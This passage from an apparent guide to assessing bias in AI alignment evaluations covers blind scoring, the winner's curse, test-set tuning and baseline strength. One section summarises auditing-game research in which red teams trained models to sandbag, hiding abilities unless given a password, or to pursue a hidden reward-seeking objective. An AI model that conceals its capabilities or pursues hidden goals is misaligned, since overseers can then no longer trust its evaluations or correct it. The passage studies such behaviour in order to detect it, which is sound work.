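Scoring is probably where independence is easiest to achieve, because builders can hide the source of each response without involving anyone else. It can also make a large difference. Suppose M's true rate of deception is 15%, or 30 of its 200 responses, but the judge model excuses one violation in five when it comes from M. Assuming that the judge never flags an honest response, the calculation is:

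reported rate = true rate × (1 − share excused) = 15% × 0.8 = 12%

If the judge catches all 40 of the baseline's deceptive responses, the paper will report a drop of 8 points when the true drop is 5. The judge's leniency towards M then accounts for more than a third of the reported effect.

If the judge had missed one violation in five from both models, the baseline's true rate would be 25% and the true drop would be 10 points. The paper would then understate M's benefit in percentage points, although the relative reduction would still be 40%. An assessor therefore needs the judge's error rate for each model separately, because a single figure for overall accuracy could hide a difference between them.

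A small spot check could easily miss it too. The six excused violations are among the 176 responses from M that the judge passed as honest. A random sample of 50 of these would contain one or two of the six on average, and none about one time in eight. A better check would be to have people reread all 336 responses that the judge passed, from both models, without knowing which model wrote each one.

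Some evidence suggests that judge models react to labels. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026), ten language models each picked 20 story elements from a list of 200, and repeated this 30 times. The same models then scored all the selections on a 7-point scale. Because the selections all drew on the same ready-made sentences, the judges couldn't recognise a model by its writing style.

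Without labels, seven of the ten judges gave their own selections higher average scores. But selections that scored well with the model that made them often scored well with other judges too. Chae and colleagues adjusted for the quality of the selections and the severity of each judge. They found an average self-preference of 0.003 points (95% interval −0.05 to 0.06) when they left out two judges that gave nearly everything similar scores, and 0.18 points when they included them. In a further analysis of all ten judges, they allowed self-preference to differ between judges and found no significant effect overall but considerable variation, so a particular judge might still favour its own selections.

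Chae and colleagues then told the judges, sometimes falsely, that each selection was their own or another language model's. The judges scored the same selection 0.43 points higher on average when it was labelled as their own, and all ten shifted in this direction. The selection's true source had no significant effect.

Chae and colleagues repeated the labelling experiment with research proposals, scored from 1 to 10. The "own" label raised the overall score by about 0.2 points but lowered the feasibility score by about 0.1, so it's hard to predict which way a label would shift a judgement about deception. They didn't test safety judgements, tasks with verifiable answers, or labels such as "safety-trained". Still, removing labels takes almost no effort, so evaluators have little reason not to do it.

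The risk of bias is most obvious when the judge is the same model that the builders fine-tuned, or when the judge's instructions reveal which responses should be better. File names and system prompts can also reveal which model wrote a response. An assessor should ask to see the exact text that the judge received, since scoring described as "automatic" may not have been blind.

Human graders also need to be blinded to the method they are grading. One study in Pitre and colleagues' review compared scale ratings from blinded and unblinded assessors within the same trials, and found that assessors who knew the treatment exaggerated its benefit by about 0.2 standard deviations (interval 0.1 to 0.4).

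Removing names may not hide which model wrote a response if M's responses have a recognisable style. Evaluators can test this by asking the scorers to guess which model wrote each response. With 200 responses from each model, a scorer who couldn't tell the models apart would be right about half the time, and would rarely exceed 55%. But if M does reduce deception, a scorer might guess well by attributing the honest responses to M. Using only responses the scorer considered honest would reduce this problem.

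A recognisable source doesn't always lead to bias. In the experiment with story elements, a simple classifier identified which of the ten models had made a selection 51% of the time, compared with 10% by chance, yet judges who saw no labels showed no clear preference for their own selections. A high guessing rate is therefore a reason to check for unequal errors, but doesn't prove they exist.

Blinding also won't help with a judge that misses deception in hedged answers, because the hedging is in the text itself. Chae and colleagues had a separate model rewrite all their research proposals in a uniform style before scoring. That could remove some misleading differences between M and the baseline, but it might also remove the deception, so rereading the original responses is safer, though slower.

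### A domain, or a sign of other biases

Even if all this is right, it doesn't settle whether independence should be a domain. Medicine has had the same argument about drug companies that pay for trials of their own products. In 2013, Cochrane published two editorials on it. Bero's *Why the Cochrane risk of bias tool should include funding source as a standard item* argued that company-funded trials favour the sponsor's product in ways that the standard domains don't capture. A sponsor can influence the question, the design, the conduct of the trial and what gets published, and the report may show no trace of this.

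Sterne disagreed in *Why the Cochrane risk of bias tool should not include funding source as a standard item*. He argued that funding can change a result only through something such as selective reporting, which a tool should assess directly. Rating a trial down because of its sponsor could also penalise a company that ran its trial well. RoB 2, which Sterne later helped to develop, has no domain for funding.

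Bero's and Sterne's supporters can both cite *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, a 2017 Cochrane review by Lundh, Lexchin and colleagues. It found that company-sponsored studies of drugs and medical devices reported favourable results about 1.27 times as often as other studies (95% interval 1.19 to 1.37). Yet the sponsored studies did no worse on allocation concealment or selective reporting, and they did better on blinding. Bero's supporters can say that the usual risk-of-bias domains don't explain the difference. Sterne's can say that company trials are at least as well conducted, and that companies may test more promising products or choose weaker comparators.

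The Cochrane result doesn't necessarily conflict with Wang and colleagues' review, which found no significant link between industry funding and effect size. Company trials are often larger, and a larger trial is more likely to produce a statistically significant result from an effect of the same size.

The disagreement largely depends on whether the other domains can detect what an interested party does. In medicine they have a reasonable chance, because trialists often register a plan and regulators may inspect the data. An AI laboratory that tests its own method usually has far fewer such obligations. It could run twenty comparisons and report only one without anyone outside knowing. Bero's argument is therefore stronger for laboratories than for drug companies.

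Sterne's argument still has force, though. Laboratories have the model weights, computing power and engineers to run large and careful tests. A laboratory that fixes its plan in advance, uses prompts from another team and scores the responses blind may well produce a less biased result than a small academic group testing its own method. Academics can also build careers on a method, so whether evaluators built the method matters much more than whether they work in industry. An outside evaluator who depends on the laboratory for fees or future access isn't entirely independent either.

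The best compromise is probably to keep independence as a domain but judge it by what the builders controlled. The domain would then mainly cover unequal care in running the test, unblinded or uneven scoring, and control over publication. An assessor shouldn't give a high-risk rating just because of the authors' employer, or count a weak baseline here as well as in its own domain because the builders chose it. Funding and competing interests belong in a note beside the rating, where they may prompt the assessor to check the other domains more closely.

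For M, "some concerns" seems right on current information. Its builders ran the test, "deceptive" leaves the scorer a lot of discretion, and the paper doesn't report what the judge model was given. Evidence that the judge model could identify M's responses, or that it missed violations more often in them than in the other responses, would justify a high-risk rating. A blind rereading that found equal error rates would remove most of the concern about scoring.

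### Alignment studies that separated the two roles

Some alignment researchers separate builders from evaluators by running an auditing game, in which one group trains a model to have a hidden flaw and another tries to find it without knowing what the first group did. Marks and colleagues ran such a game in 2025 with a model whose hidden objective was to get high scores from its reward system. According to *AuditBench* (2026), a later collection of models with hidden behaviours, three of the four blinded teams found the objective.

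In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) set the harder problem of detecting sandbagging, in which a model conceals what it can do. Researchers from the UK AI Security Institute, FAR.AI and Anthropic formed a red team, which prepared five models, and a blue team, which had to identify the sandbagging ones. A referee enforced the rules and judged the blue team's evidence.

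The red team trained two of the models to perform badly on some tests unless the input contained a password. Entering the password showed that the ability was still there, so the correct answers didn't depend on anybody's opinion. The other three models were harmless, but the red team gave some of them odd habits, such as switching languages, to provoke false alarms.

The blue team first had 160 person-hours to read transcripts, try different prompts and examine the models' activations. It classified one of the five models correctly. It flagged all three harmless models and concluded that only Cedar, which was sandbagging, was fit for deployment. After another 80 person-hours, in which it could also train the models, it had two right. Random guessing would get two or three right on average.

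In an earlier practice game, the red team made only a token effort to deceive. Reading transcripts and varying the prompts mostly worked in that game, although the blue team missed one of the two sandbagging models. If the blue team had built its own test models, it might well have stopped at a similar test and reported that these techniques were fairly effective.

This arrangement did well on three of the signalling questions. People with no stake in the detection techniques chose the test, the blue team worked without knowing the answers, and the password showed which models were sandbagging. Control over publication was less separate because members of both teams wrote the paper together, though they did publish an embarrassing result.

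But the red team wasn't neutral in Boulesteix and colleagues' sense. Its job was to defeat the blue team, and it chose the models and tasks with that in mind. The result is informative about a malicious developer but may be too pessimistic about sandbagging that arises by accident. Taylor and colleagues also say that one blue team and ten models across both games are too few to estimate how often the techniques would succeed.

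### What independence costs

Separating the roles can also introduce errors. The blue team ran out of time before it could train one of the harmless models, Yew, or try training on the hacking task where the other sandbagging model, Oak, was underperforming. Later analysis by both teams suggested that with this training, the blue team would probably have judged both models correctly. Taylor and colleagues rightly warn that success after learning the answers is weak evidence of what a blinded team would have achieved. But the analysis still suggests that the deadline, not the techniques, caused some of the failure.

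Lack of access is another problem. In the game Marks and colleagues ran, the team that failed was the only one without the model's weights and training data. Someone who tests M through a public chat interface may be unable to remove the fine-tuning, and so may have no proper baseline.

Outsiders may also run a method badly. Nießl and colleagues acknowledge that their results depended partly on their expertise with each method, and they left out two competing methods they couldn't get to work. Most of the papers they considered had no usable public code for reproducing the results. Boulesteix and Eugster (2018), in a shorter letter also called *A plea for neutral comparison studies in computational sciences*, add that neutral studies tend to apply every method in the same standardised way, which ignores the adjustments a skilled user would make.

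When outside evaluators apply a method incorrectly, they usually make it look worse than it is. The builders can prevent many of these mistakes by supplying code and recommended settings, and by checking the evaluators' setup before anyone sees a result. The evaluators should still choose the prompts, control the scoring, and record any advice they receive. Without the setup check, an assessor would have no good way to tell whether a smaller effect in the outside test means that the builders exaggerated or that the evaluators used the method incorrectly.

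## Checking how settings, seeds and prompts were chosen

Even an evaluator with no stake in method M could make it look too good. Suppose the builders supply ten versions of M, trained with different settings. The evaluator tests them all on the same 200 prompts and reports the one that deceives least. This version may well be one of the better ones, but it was probably also lucky with the prompts, because the evaluator chose it by its score on them. Its measured rate of deception will be too low on average, even if the judge model makes no mistakes.

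Choosing the version that scores best on a test is sensible, but reporting that same score introduces a bias that statisticians call the winner's curse. This bias can affect anything researchers choose by its test result, such as a training setting, a checkpoint (a copy of the model saved during training), a seed or the wording of a prompt.

### How much the best of several tries exaggerates

If k versions are really equally good, the average exaggeration is roughly:

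expected inflation = standard error × expected maximum of k standard normal draws

The standard error is the typical size of the random error in one version's score. The second term is the average of the largest of k random numbers drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1.

Suppose M's fine-tuning does nothing, so all ten versions deceive at the baseline's rate of 20%. On 200 prompts, the standard error is √(0.2 × 0.8/200), or 2.83 percentage points. The best of ten draws is expected to beat the mean by 1.54 standard errors, so the best version will look about 4.4 points better than it is, on average. That is more than half of M's reported drop of 8 points.

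| Tries | Expected maximum | Inflation, independent errors | Inflation, errors correlated at 0.5 | Inflation from picking the best training seed, spread of 3 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.16 | 3.3 points | 2.3 points | 3.5 points |
| 10 | 1.54 | 4.4 points | 3.1 points | 4.6 points |
| 20 | 1.87 | 5.3 points | 3.7 points | 5.6 points |

The fourth column adjusts for the tendency of versions of one method to fail on the same prompts. An error that all the versions share doesn't affect which one scores highest, so the assessor multiplies the standard error by √(1 − correlation). A correlation of 0.5 is a guess for M, but one study gives it some support. In *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, Hu and Tang (2026) had language models rewrite their own instructions and found that competing rewrites shared about half of the error variance in their measured gains. Retrained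 models may differ more than rewritten instructions do, which would lower the correlation.

The last column replaces the standard error with the standard deviation between training runs that differ only in their seed. If that standard deviation is 3 points, the best of five runs will be about 3.5 points better than a typical run.

Most of the inflation comes from the first few tries. Picking the better of two versions of M adds 1.6 points, while going from ten versions to twenty adds only 0.9. An assessor who can't tell whether the builders tried ten or twenty can therefore still make a useful estimate. Looking up the expected maximum is better than using the common approximation √(2 ln k), which is much too high when k is small. Hu and Tang give the example of four tries, where the approximation is 1.67 but the correct value is 1.03.

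The formula assumes that the versions are equally good. If they aren't, part of the winner's lead is real. Suppose the true rates of ten versions had a standard deviation of 2.8 points, the same as the random error. With independent errors, the winner would appear to lead the average version by about 6.2 points but would really lead by 3.1, so the inflation would be 3.1 points instead of 4.4.

Picking the highest of many scores can overstate how good the winner is, as public leaderboards show. In *SOTA or Luck?*, Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026) studied the scores of 173 models on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software engineering tasks. They estimated that the two tied leaders' score of 79.2% was 0.9 points too high. Their formula would have given an overestimate of nearly 5 points if all 173 models had been equally good, with independent errors. Across 14 benchmarks, they estimated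 that the top score was between 0.09 and 3.86 points too high.

Even an estimated inflation of 0.9 points can matter when margins are small. The top score on SWE-bench Verified rose 13 times in 2025, and seven of those rises were smaller than that. In this case, readers made the selection by looking at the top of the list.

Xu and colleagues checked their correction by ranking the models on half of the tasks and rescoring them on the other half. The correction reduced the average error in the top score across benchmarks from 2.38 points to 0.73. An assessor who has prompt-by-prompt results for every version of M can similarly choose the best version on 100 prompts, score it on the other 100, and repeat with many random splits.

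### Tuning on the test set

Picking among finished runs uses the test results once. Builders tune on the test set when they look at the results, change the method, and test again on the same items. For example, they might read the 24 prompts on which M still deceived and add training examples of similar situations. M would then improve on those prompts, perhaps without improving much on others.

Hu and Tang measured this kind of bias in a pre-registered study, with the design and hypotheses written down before the first run. In each round, a model wrote four new versions of its instructions, scored them on a fixed set of items, and kept the best if it beat the current version. Hu and Tang then compared the final score with accuracy on 600 items not used in the process. The final score was 13 to 20 points too high when 16 items were used for selection, and 1 to 5 points too high with 256.

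The process could also report progress when there was none. Hu and Tang gave a newer model instructions that already worked well, then continued the process with 16 items. In the four planned runs on each of two tasks, the reported gains averaged 12.5 and 14.1 points, while accuracy on unseen items changed by −2.2 and 0.0 points.

It's hard to calculate the inflation from repeated tuning, because each version depends on earlier results. Hu and Tang tried a version of the best-of-k calculation on GEPA, a program that improves prompts automatically. Where the inflation was large, it was 1.1 to 1.9 times the predicted amount. Inflation doesn't necessarily grow with every round, because once a version gets a lucky score, later versions have to beat that score on the same items, which is harder to do by luck alone. In the self-rewriting experiments, the inflation for later changes was smaller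 than the calculation predicted.

M's test set of 200 prompts is close in size to the larger set in these experiments, so it seems plausible that M's score is inflated by a few points if the builders tuned on that set. But the experiments used classification and school mathematics tasks, and changed only the models' instructions. Fine-tuning changes the model itself and gives builders more room to fit particular prompts, so the bias for M could be larger.

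A new test of the same kind can sometimes reveal the problem. In *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025) retested models trained to solve mathematics problems. Several models trained with reinforcement learning improved on the 2024 problems from AIME, an American competition, but improved little or not at all on the 2025 problems. Hochlehnert and colleagues interpret this as overfitting. Contamination could produce the same pattern, so an assessor who sees it should check both domains.

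A single domain with separate signalling questions for tuning and picking seems better than two domains, because builders who test, adjust and retest are doing both, and nobody could separate the two. There is still a reasonable case for splitting the domain, since builders can tune on the test set and then report every seed of the final version, or tune on separate items and then report only the best seed. The best-of-k formula also works better for picking than for tuning.

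### How much seeds and prompts matter

Concern about seeds is older than today's language models. Herrmann and colleagues quote a 2018 paper by Henderson and others, which found that random seeds helped make deep reinforcement learning results hard to reproduce.

It's important to distinguish a language model's training seed from its sampling seed. The training seed affects the model itself, for instance through the order of the training examples, while the sampling seed affects only which answer the finished model gives.

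The most relevant evidence on training seeds for M comes from Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*. They fine-tuned two small models on two harmless data sets, using five seeds for each combination, and measured how often the models complied with 440 unsafe requests. In the most extreme case, compliance ranged from 73% to 82% across the five seeds, a gap larger than M's whole effect. That range corresponds to a standard deviation of roughly 4 points. Most of the other cases varied less, so a spread of 3 points is a plausible assumption for M, though perhaps a little high.

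Larger models' scores can also vary with the seed. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) reports three training runs of a 35-billion-parameter model that differed only in their seed. The runs scored 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4. Their standard deviation of 4.4 points was larger than the effect of any change to the data or training recipe that the researchers tested. Reporting only the best run would have overstated the average by 2.6 points.

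Fraser and colleagues' main finding held despite this variation. Fine-tuning on the original data sets made the models substantially more likely to comply with unsafe requests in every case. Seed variation mainly threatens small effects, and many alignment papers report differences of only a few points.

Sampling seeds matter most on small tests. Hochlehnert and colleagues tested nine models 20 times each on three sets of mathematics problems. The 2024 AIME set has only 30 problems, so one extra correct answer adds 3.3 percentage points. They report standard deviations of 5 to 15 points between seeds in their text, but the table for their later, standardised retest shows mostly about 2 to 9 points on the AIME set. On a set of 500 problems, most are below 2 points.

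This changed some conclusions. The builders of the OpenRS models had reported gains of 10 to 15 points on several tests, but Hochlehnert and colleagues found no significant improvement over the starting model. On the 2024 AIME problems, the starting model averaged 28.7% over ten seeds, and the three OpenRS models averaged 28.9%, 31.3% and 29.7%. Not every reported gain disappeared, since another model, DeepScaleR, reached 37.0% and also improved on other tests. Hochlehnert and colleagues recommend at least ten seeds for small tests.

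Safety test results can also change with the seed and temperature. Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, gave 876 harmful requests to four models, using five seeds at each of four temperatures (temperature controls how random a model's answers are). For 18% to 28% of requests, depending on the model, a judge didn't give all 20 answers the same label. Even at temperature zero, where answers should hardly vary, the label changed for 5% to 12% of requests. Some of this variation came from the judge rather than the model.

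These percentages are shares of unstable prompts. A model's overall refusal rate moves by less than 18 to 28 points, because some requests change from refusal to compliance while others change the other way, and much of this cancels out. A request counts as unstable even if only one answer in 20 gets a different label. For an assessor, the spread of the overall rate is more useful than the share of unstable prompts.

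Some test results are fairly stable across random draws of questions. *DERELAB* (2026), a benchmark for logical reasoning, tested eight models on 20 random draws of its questions. Differences between models and conditions accounted for about 95% of the variation in scores. But the researchers used easy questions and didn't retrain any of the models, so this doesn't show that training runs are stable.

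The system prompt, the general instructions a model receives before the user's request, can affect results much more than the seed does. *RefusalBench* (2026), which measures refusals of biology requests, compared four wordings of the system prompt on 36 requests. Refusal rates varied by up to 6.7 percentage points for two Anthropic models, but by 26.7 to 86.7 points for three models from other companies. A wording that asks for caution would naturally increase refusals, so neutral rewordings may matter less. Still, developers who tried several system prompts and reported only the one that favoured their method could make it look much more effective than it is.

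Removing individual prompts after seeing the results can be even more damaging. Suppose M's builders started with 210 prompts, on which the baseline deceived 40 times and M 34 times, a drop of about 3 percentage points. If they then removed ten prompts on which only M had deceived, perhaps because the prompts seemed ambiguous, they would get the reported figures of 20% and 12%. Each removal might have a sensible explanation, so builders should decide what counts as ambiguous before they see any answers.

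### What an assessor should ask

The usual protection against this bias is a validation set, a group of items kept apart from the test set and used to make choices. The builders compare all their versions on the validation set, freeze the one that scores best, and run it on the test set once. Its validation score will still be too good, but its test score won't be, because luck on the test items didn't affect the choice.

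| Signalling question | Evidence of good practice | Sign of a problem |
|---|---|---|
| Did the builders make every choice about the method without seeing results on the test items? | Code and logs that show a separate validation set | The paper mentions only one set of items, or reports the "best checkpoint" on the test set |
| Does the record show how many settings, checkpoints and versions they scored on the test items? | A log that includes abandoned runs | Only the final version appears, with unusual settings and no explanation |
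| Did they fix the seeds, prompts and system prompt before seeing results? | A dated public file | The number of prompts changes without explanation |
| Does the paper show the spread between runs? | A result for every seed | One figure, or the best of several |

If the builders used the test items to choose settings, seeds or prompts, the assessor should estimate how much this could have inflated the reported effect before deciding on a rating. A possible inflation of 2 points matters little if the reported drop is 40 points, but a great deal if it is 3. A high-risk rating makes sense if the choice could explain a large part of the effect.

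Builders sometimes end their search with several good versions. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*, suggest freezing this shortlist and using a separate pool of items to produce the reported score. They repeatedly split the pool, use one part to decide how much weight each version gets, and score the weighted result on the other part. The score then includes the effect of choosing among versions, but no item is used for both choosing and scoring within a split.

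Zhang and colleagues also distinguish the performance of the version that happened to win from the performance to expect if someone repeated the whole process. If M's builders trained five copies and used a validation set to pick the best, its test score would be an unbiased estimate for that copy, and anyone who downloaded it could expect the reported performance. But someone who trains a new copy with the same method should expect the average of the five, which could be about 3.5 points worse. Whether picking the best seed causes bias therefore depends on the claim the assessor wrote down. "Method M reduces deception" is a claim about the method, so the average is the right estimate.

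Researchers can easily settle prompts and system prompts in advance. *RefusalBench* published a frozen version of its 141 main prompts before testing any model, specified its statistical tests beforehand, and used one system prompt throughout. Its researchers had looked at pilot results when choosing that system prompt, but they were comparing ways to run the test and had no method of their own to favour.

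Papers often don't report the spread of their results. Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* and found that 79% relied mainly or entirely on simple pass-or-fail rates, typically without confidence intervals. If a paper gives the number of items, an assessor can calculate the error from the choice of prompts, but measuring how much results vary between training runs requires repeating the training.

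For M, the answers to the first three questions are "no information", and the paper reports only one run, so it shows no spread. If the fine-tuning had no average effect but training runs varied by 3 points, the combined standard deviation would be √(2.83² + 3²), or about 4.1 points. The best of ten runs would then show a drop of about 6.3 points, and the best of about two dozen would show the full 8. "Some concerns" therefore seems right. Logs showing that the builders picked M from ten or more runs on these 200 prompts would justify a high-risk rating, while a dated plan for a single run would justify a low one. The baseline strength domain covers whether they gave the baseline as many tries.

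### When many training runs are too expensive

Avoiding this bias doesn't require many runs, so it is possible even for models that are too expensive to train five or ten times. A single run with a seed fixed in advance gives an imprecise but unbiased estimate of how well a method works, while reporting only the best of five runs gives a biased one. An assessor shouldn't raise a concern in this domain just because a paper reports a single run, but should check whether there were others.

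Builders should still show how imprecise a single run is. One way that takes less compute is to repeat the training on only one model. *DACE* (2026) compared its safety-training method with a rival on one of its three models, using three seeds for each method, and reported every result. The main differences in safety were 10 to 100 times larger than the spread between seeds. Some differences on other measures were within that spread, and the paper treated them as noise.

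Researchers can also generate several sets of answers from a finished model, which takes much less compute than training another one. *SHARD* (2026), which describes another alignment method, reports doing this because there weren't enough resources to retrain every model. Two models each answered the same 50 prompts five times, and the results varied by only a few points. But this measures only sampling variation, and the paper acknowledges that it doesn't replace retraining with several seeds.

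If retraining is impossible, an assessor can use the seed spread from similar work to widen the interval. In the more favourable case earlier, where M never deceived on a prompt that the baseline had answered honestly, the interval for its effect was about 4 to 12 points. Adding a seed spread of 3 points at each end would widen it to about 1 to 15. This adjustment is rough, because a spread measured on small models may not apply to large ones. The true spread could be larger or smaller, given the 4.4-point spread in the 35-billion-parameter model.

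The objection is also weaker for much alignment research than for developing new models, because that research requires only fine-tuning an existing model. Fraser and colleagues produced 150 fine-tuned checkpoints, though from small models.

Checking for test-set tuning doesn't require any training. In Hu and Tang's experiments with 16 selection items, testing the first and last versions on 64 new items removed the average bias in the reported gain and reduced the typical error from 15.5 points to 5.7. An error of 5.7 points would still be too large to confirm a drop of 8 points. With 200 new prompts, the standard error for M would be roughly 2 to 4 points, depending on how many prompts changed in each direction. The evaluators would need only 400 new responses.

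## Checking the strength of the baselines

Even with blind scoring and fresh prompts, method M's drop of 8 points would still depend on what its builders compared it with. They used the same model without the fine-tuning, and don't report asking that model to be honest. Suppose a careful system prompt alone lowers the rate of deception from 20% to 15%. Anyone could write such a prompt in an afternoon, so only 3 of the 8 points belong to M:

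benefit due to M = total drop − drop from the simple alternative = 8 − 5 = 3 points

A three-point difference is six responses out of 200. Suppose the prompted model deceived on 16 prompts where M didn't, and M deceived on 10 where the prompted model didn't. The 95% interval for the difference would then run from about −2 to 8 points. Evaluators would need roughly 1,100 prompts for an 80% chance of detecting a three-point difference. So a test large enough to detect an improvement over the weak baseline may be far too small to detect one over the strong baseline.

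People can also use the system prompt and M together. If the combination lowers the deception rate to 8%, 7 points below the rate with the prompt alone, M is more useful than it appears from the subtraction. Evaluators can check this by testing the original model and M, each with and without the prompt, which requires only 400 more responses.

It is debatable whether a missing baseline is a bias, so the assessor should go by the paper's conclusion. If the paper concludes only that fine-tuning changed this model, the missing prompt is an applicability problem, because the 8 points may be an accurate comparison with the untuned model. RoB 2 has no domain for the choice of comparator, and similar reasoning put construct validity under applicability. If the paper recommends M as a way to reduce deception, it implicitly compares M with what people could do otherwise, so the missing prompt biases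 the result. The missing prompt also biases the result if the paper credits the whole drop to M's design. A badly tuned baseline is always a source of bias, because the paper then reports the wrong number for the comparison it names.

### Three ways a baseline can be weak

Baselines may be weak because they leave out the obvious simple alternative, because the evaluators tuned them badly, or because they had less data, compute or information than the method.

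For alignment methods, the simple alternatives to look for are a plain prompt, ordinary fine-tuning, a linear probe, and a random or placebo intervention. A placebo for M would be the same amount of fine-tuning on neutral text, and a placebo for steering would be a random vector of the same length as the real one. Placebos matter because Fraser and colleagues found that even fine-tuning on harmless data can make a model less safe. If fine-tuning on neutral text made M's model more deceptive, comparing M's results with the untuned model would understate what M's training examples achieve.

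A poorly tuned baseline is harder to spot. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook-style guide, defines a strong baseline as one that researchers tune with at least as much care and compute as their own method. It recommends stating the tuning budget, such as 30 validation runs for every algorithm. Herrmann and colleagues cite a 2018 study by Melis and others in which an older type of language model, once properly tuned, outperformed newer designs that had supposedly replaced it.

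An equal budget for the baseline and the method can mean equal compute or an equal number of attempts. Testing a new prompt wording may take a minute, while a fine-tuning run takes a day, so equal compute could allow more than a thousand wordings for each run. An equal number of attempts seems a sensible minimum. The evaluators should choose the best wording on a validation set, just as they would choose the best version of the method.

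Unequal resources can produce a gap in performance even when both methods are well tuned. If M was trained on 5,000 labelled examples and the ordinary fine-tuning baseline on 500, the extra data might explain the whole difference. Papers often don't make clear whether resources were equal. Rezaee found that budgets were unclear in most of the studies rated with SRB-6.

| Weakness | Signalling question | Reassuring answer | Worrying answer |
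|---|---|---|---|
| Missing alternative | Did the evaluators test the simple alternatives that suit this kind of claim? | They tested a system prompt, ordinary fine-tuning and a placebo | They tested only the untouched model |
| Missing alternative | If they left one out, did they give a good reason? | The model doesn't accept system prompts | They don't mention the omission |
| Poor tuning | Did each alternative get as many attempts as the method, scored outside the test set? | Ten settings each | Thirty settings for the method and default settings for the baseline |
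| Poor tuning | Does the baseline perform about as well as in other researchers' work? | Its score is close to published results | Its score is far lower, or comes from a different test |
| Unequal resources | Did both sides have the same examples, labels and compute? | Both used the same 5,000 examples | Only the method used labelled data |
| Unequal resources | Did the evaluators compare them at equal side effects? | Both models refuse equally often | The method deceives less but refuses far more |

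Baselines can also be unfairly strong. An evaluator who gives the system prompt fifty attempts and M only one will understate M's benefit, so an assessor should answer these questions for both M and the baseline.

### What happened in research on fluids

The best evidence on how much weak baselines matter comes from physics. Standard numerical solvers can approximate the equations that describe moving fluids, but accurate solutions take time, and many papers report that machine learning is faster. McGreivy and Hakim (2024), in *Weak baselines and reporting biases lead to overoptimism in machine learning*, found 82 articles that compared the two. Of these, 76 claimed an advantage for machine learning, and McGreivy and Hakim checked each of the 76 against two rules:

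- Compare the methods at equal accuracy or equal running time.
- Compare with an efficient numerical method.

The first rule is necessary because a standard solver also runs faster at a coarser setting. Without the rule, someone could compare a solver at a coarse setting with the same solver at a fine setting and find a speedup of hundreds of times.

Sixty of the 76 articles (79%) had a weak baseline. According to the published ratings, 42 broke the first rule and 25 broke the second, with seven breaking both. McGreivy and Hakim passed an article when they were unsure, so the real share could be higher. The articles with weak baselines tended to report larger gains.

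McGreivy and Hakim then reproduced ten of the results with stronger baselines. The standard solver beat the machine-learning one in seven cases. The machine-learning solver kept a smaller advantage in the other three, where two speed-ups of about 1,000 times fell to seven times. They concentrated on highly cited articles about fairly simple problems, so seven in ten isn't an estimate for the whole field. Their results do show that a weak baseline can reverse a conclusion as well as exaggerate it.

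The first rule has a close equivalent for alignment methods. A method could reduce deception simply by making the model refuse more questions, and so could a prompt urging caution. A fair test would compare the method and the prompt at the same refusal rate. Detectors should likewise be compared at the same false-alarm rate.

In *NIPS*, Király, Mateen and Sonabend (2018) reviewed 121 papers on new prediction methods from the 2017 meeting of NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. Of these, 110 (91%) didn't compare the method with an uninformed guess, such as always giving the most common answer. Only 66 (55%) reported a justified state-of-the-art baseline, and three of the other 55 included a reason for not having one.

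Király and colleagues checked whether the baseline comparisons were included, but not whether omitting them inflated the results. Readers can sometimes work out the score from guessing themselves, but an uninformed baseline is worth requesting when bad behaviour is rare. For example, if 5% of responses are deceptive, a detector that never flags a response is 95% accurate.

### Prompts against sparse autoencoders

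Alignment researchers have recently had their own dispute about baselines, over sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that represents a model's activations as a combination of many "features", only a few of which are active at a time. Researchers hope each feature corresponds to a recognisable concept. If so, they could detect a concept by reading its feature, or steer the model towards the concept by increasing that feature.

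*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared sparse autoencoders with simpler methods on 500 concepts in two open-weight Gemma models. For steering, a judge model scored each response from 0 to 2 on each of three criteria: including the concept, following the instruction, and fluency. The overall score was the harmonic mean of the three, so a response that scored zero on any of them got zero overall. Wu and colleagues tuned each method separately, and used half of the instructions to choose the steering strength and the other half for scoring.

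For detection, the score in the table is the probability that a method ranks a text containing the concept above one that doesn't, so random guessing would score 0.5.

| Method | Steering (0 to 2) | Detection (0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Plain prompt | 0.894 | 0.929 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 0.676 | not tested |
| LoRA, a cheaper form of fine-tuning | 0.615 | not tested |
| ReFT-r1, Wu and colleagues' own method | 0.543 | 0.938 |
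| Difference in means | 0.239 | 0.942 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 0.165 | 0.695 |
| Sparse autoencoder, feature chosen with labelled data | 0.157 | 0.917 |
| Linear probe | 0.098 | 0.940 |
| Word counts | not tested | 0.914 |

(The difference-in-means method subtracts the average activation on texts without the concept from the average on texts with it. Wu and colleagues tested ordinary fine-tuning only on the smaller model and 20 concepts.)

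The plain prompt, which another language model wrote from a description of the concept, scored more than five times as high at steering as the sparse autoencoder and also beat ReFT-r1. Wu and colleagues had an interest in showing that ReFT-r1 was better than sparse autoencoders, but not in showing that prompting was better than ReFT-r1, so the result for prompting is especially credible.

Sparse autoencoders learn from unlabelled text, whereas most of the methods they were compared with, such as the linear probe, used up to 144 labelled examples per concept. Wu and colleagues therefore also used those examples to choose the best autoencoder feature for each concept. This raised the detection score from 0.695 to 0.917 but didn't improve steering. The difference in labelled data seems to explain most of the gap in detection and little of the gap in steering.

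The linear probe was nearly the best method for detection and almost useless for steering, so an assessor who calls a baseline strong must say for which claim. A classifier that used only word counts and ignored the model's activations did almost as well as the best detection methods. This trivial baseline shows a weakness in the test rather than in a method, because the vocabulary of the texts, which a language model wrote, must be enough to identify many of the concepts.

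### Later studies of steering

Wu and colleagues acknowledged that the automatically generated labels for the features were often poor, and later researchers improved on this. *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025) raised the average steering score on the smaller Gemma model from 0.133 to 0.328 by selecting features more carefully. That is still less than half of prompting's score on the same model in AxBench. *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (2025) also filtered the features. Sparse autoencoders then scored highest of the activation-editing methods at one layer of the model and reached 90.7% of the best method's score at another layer.

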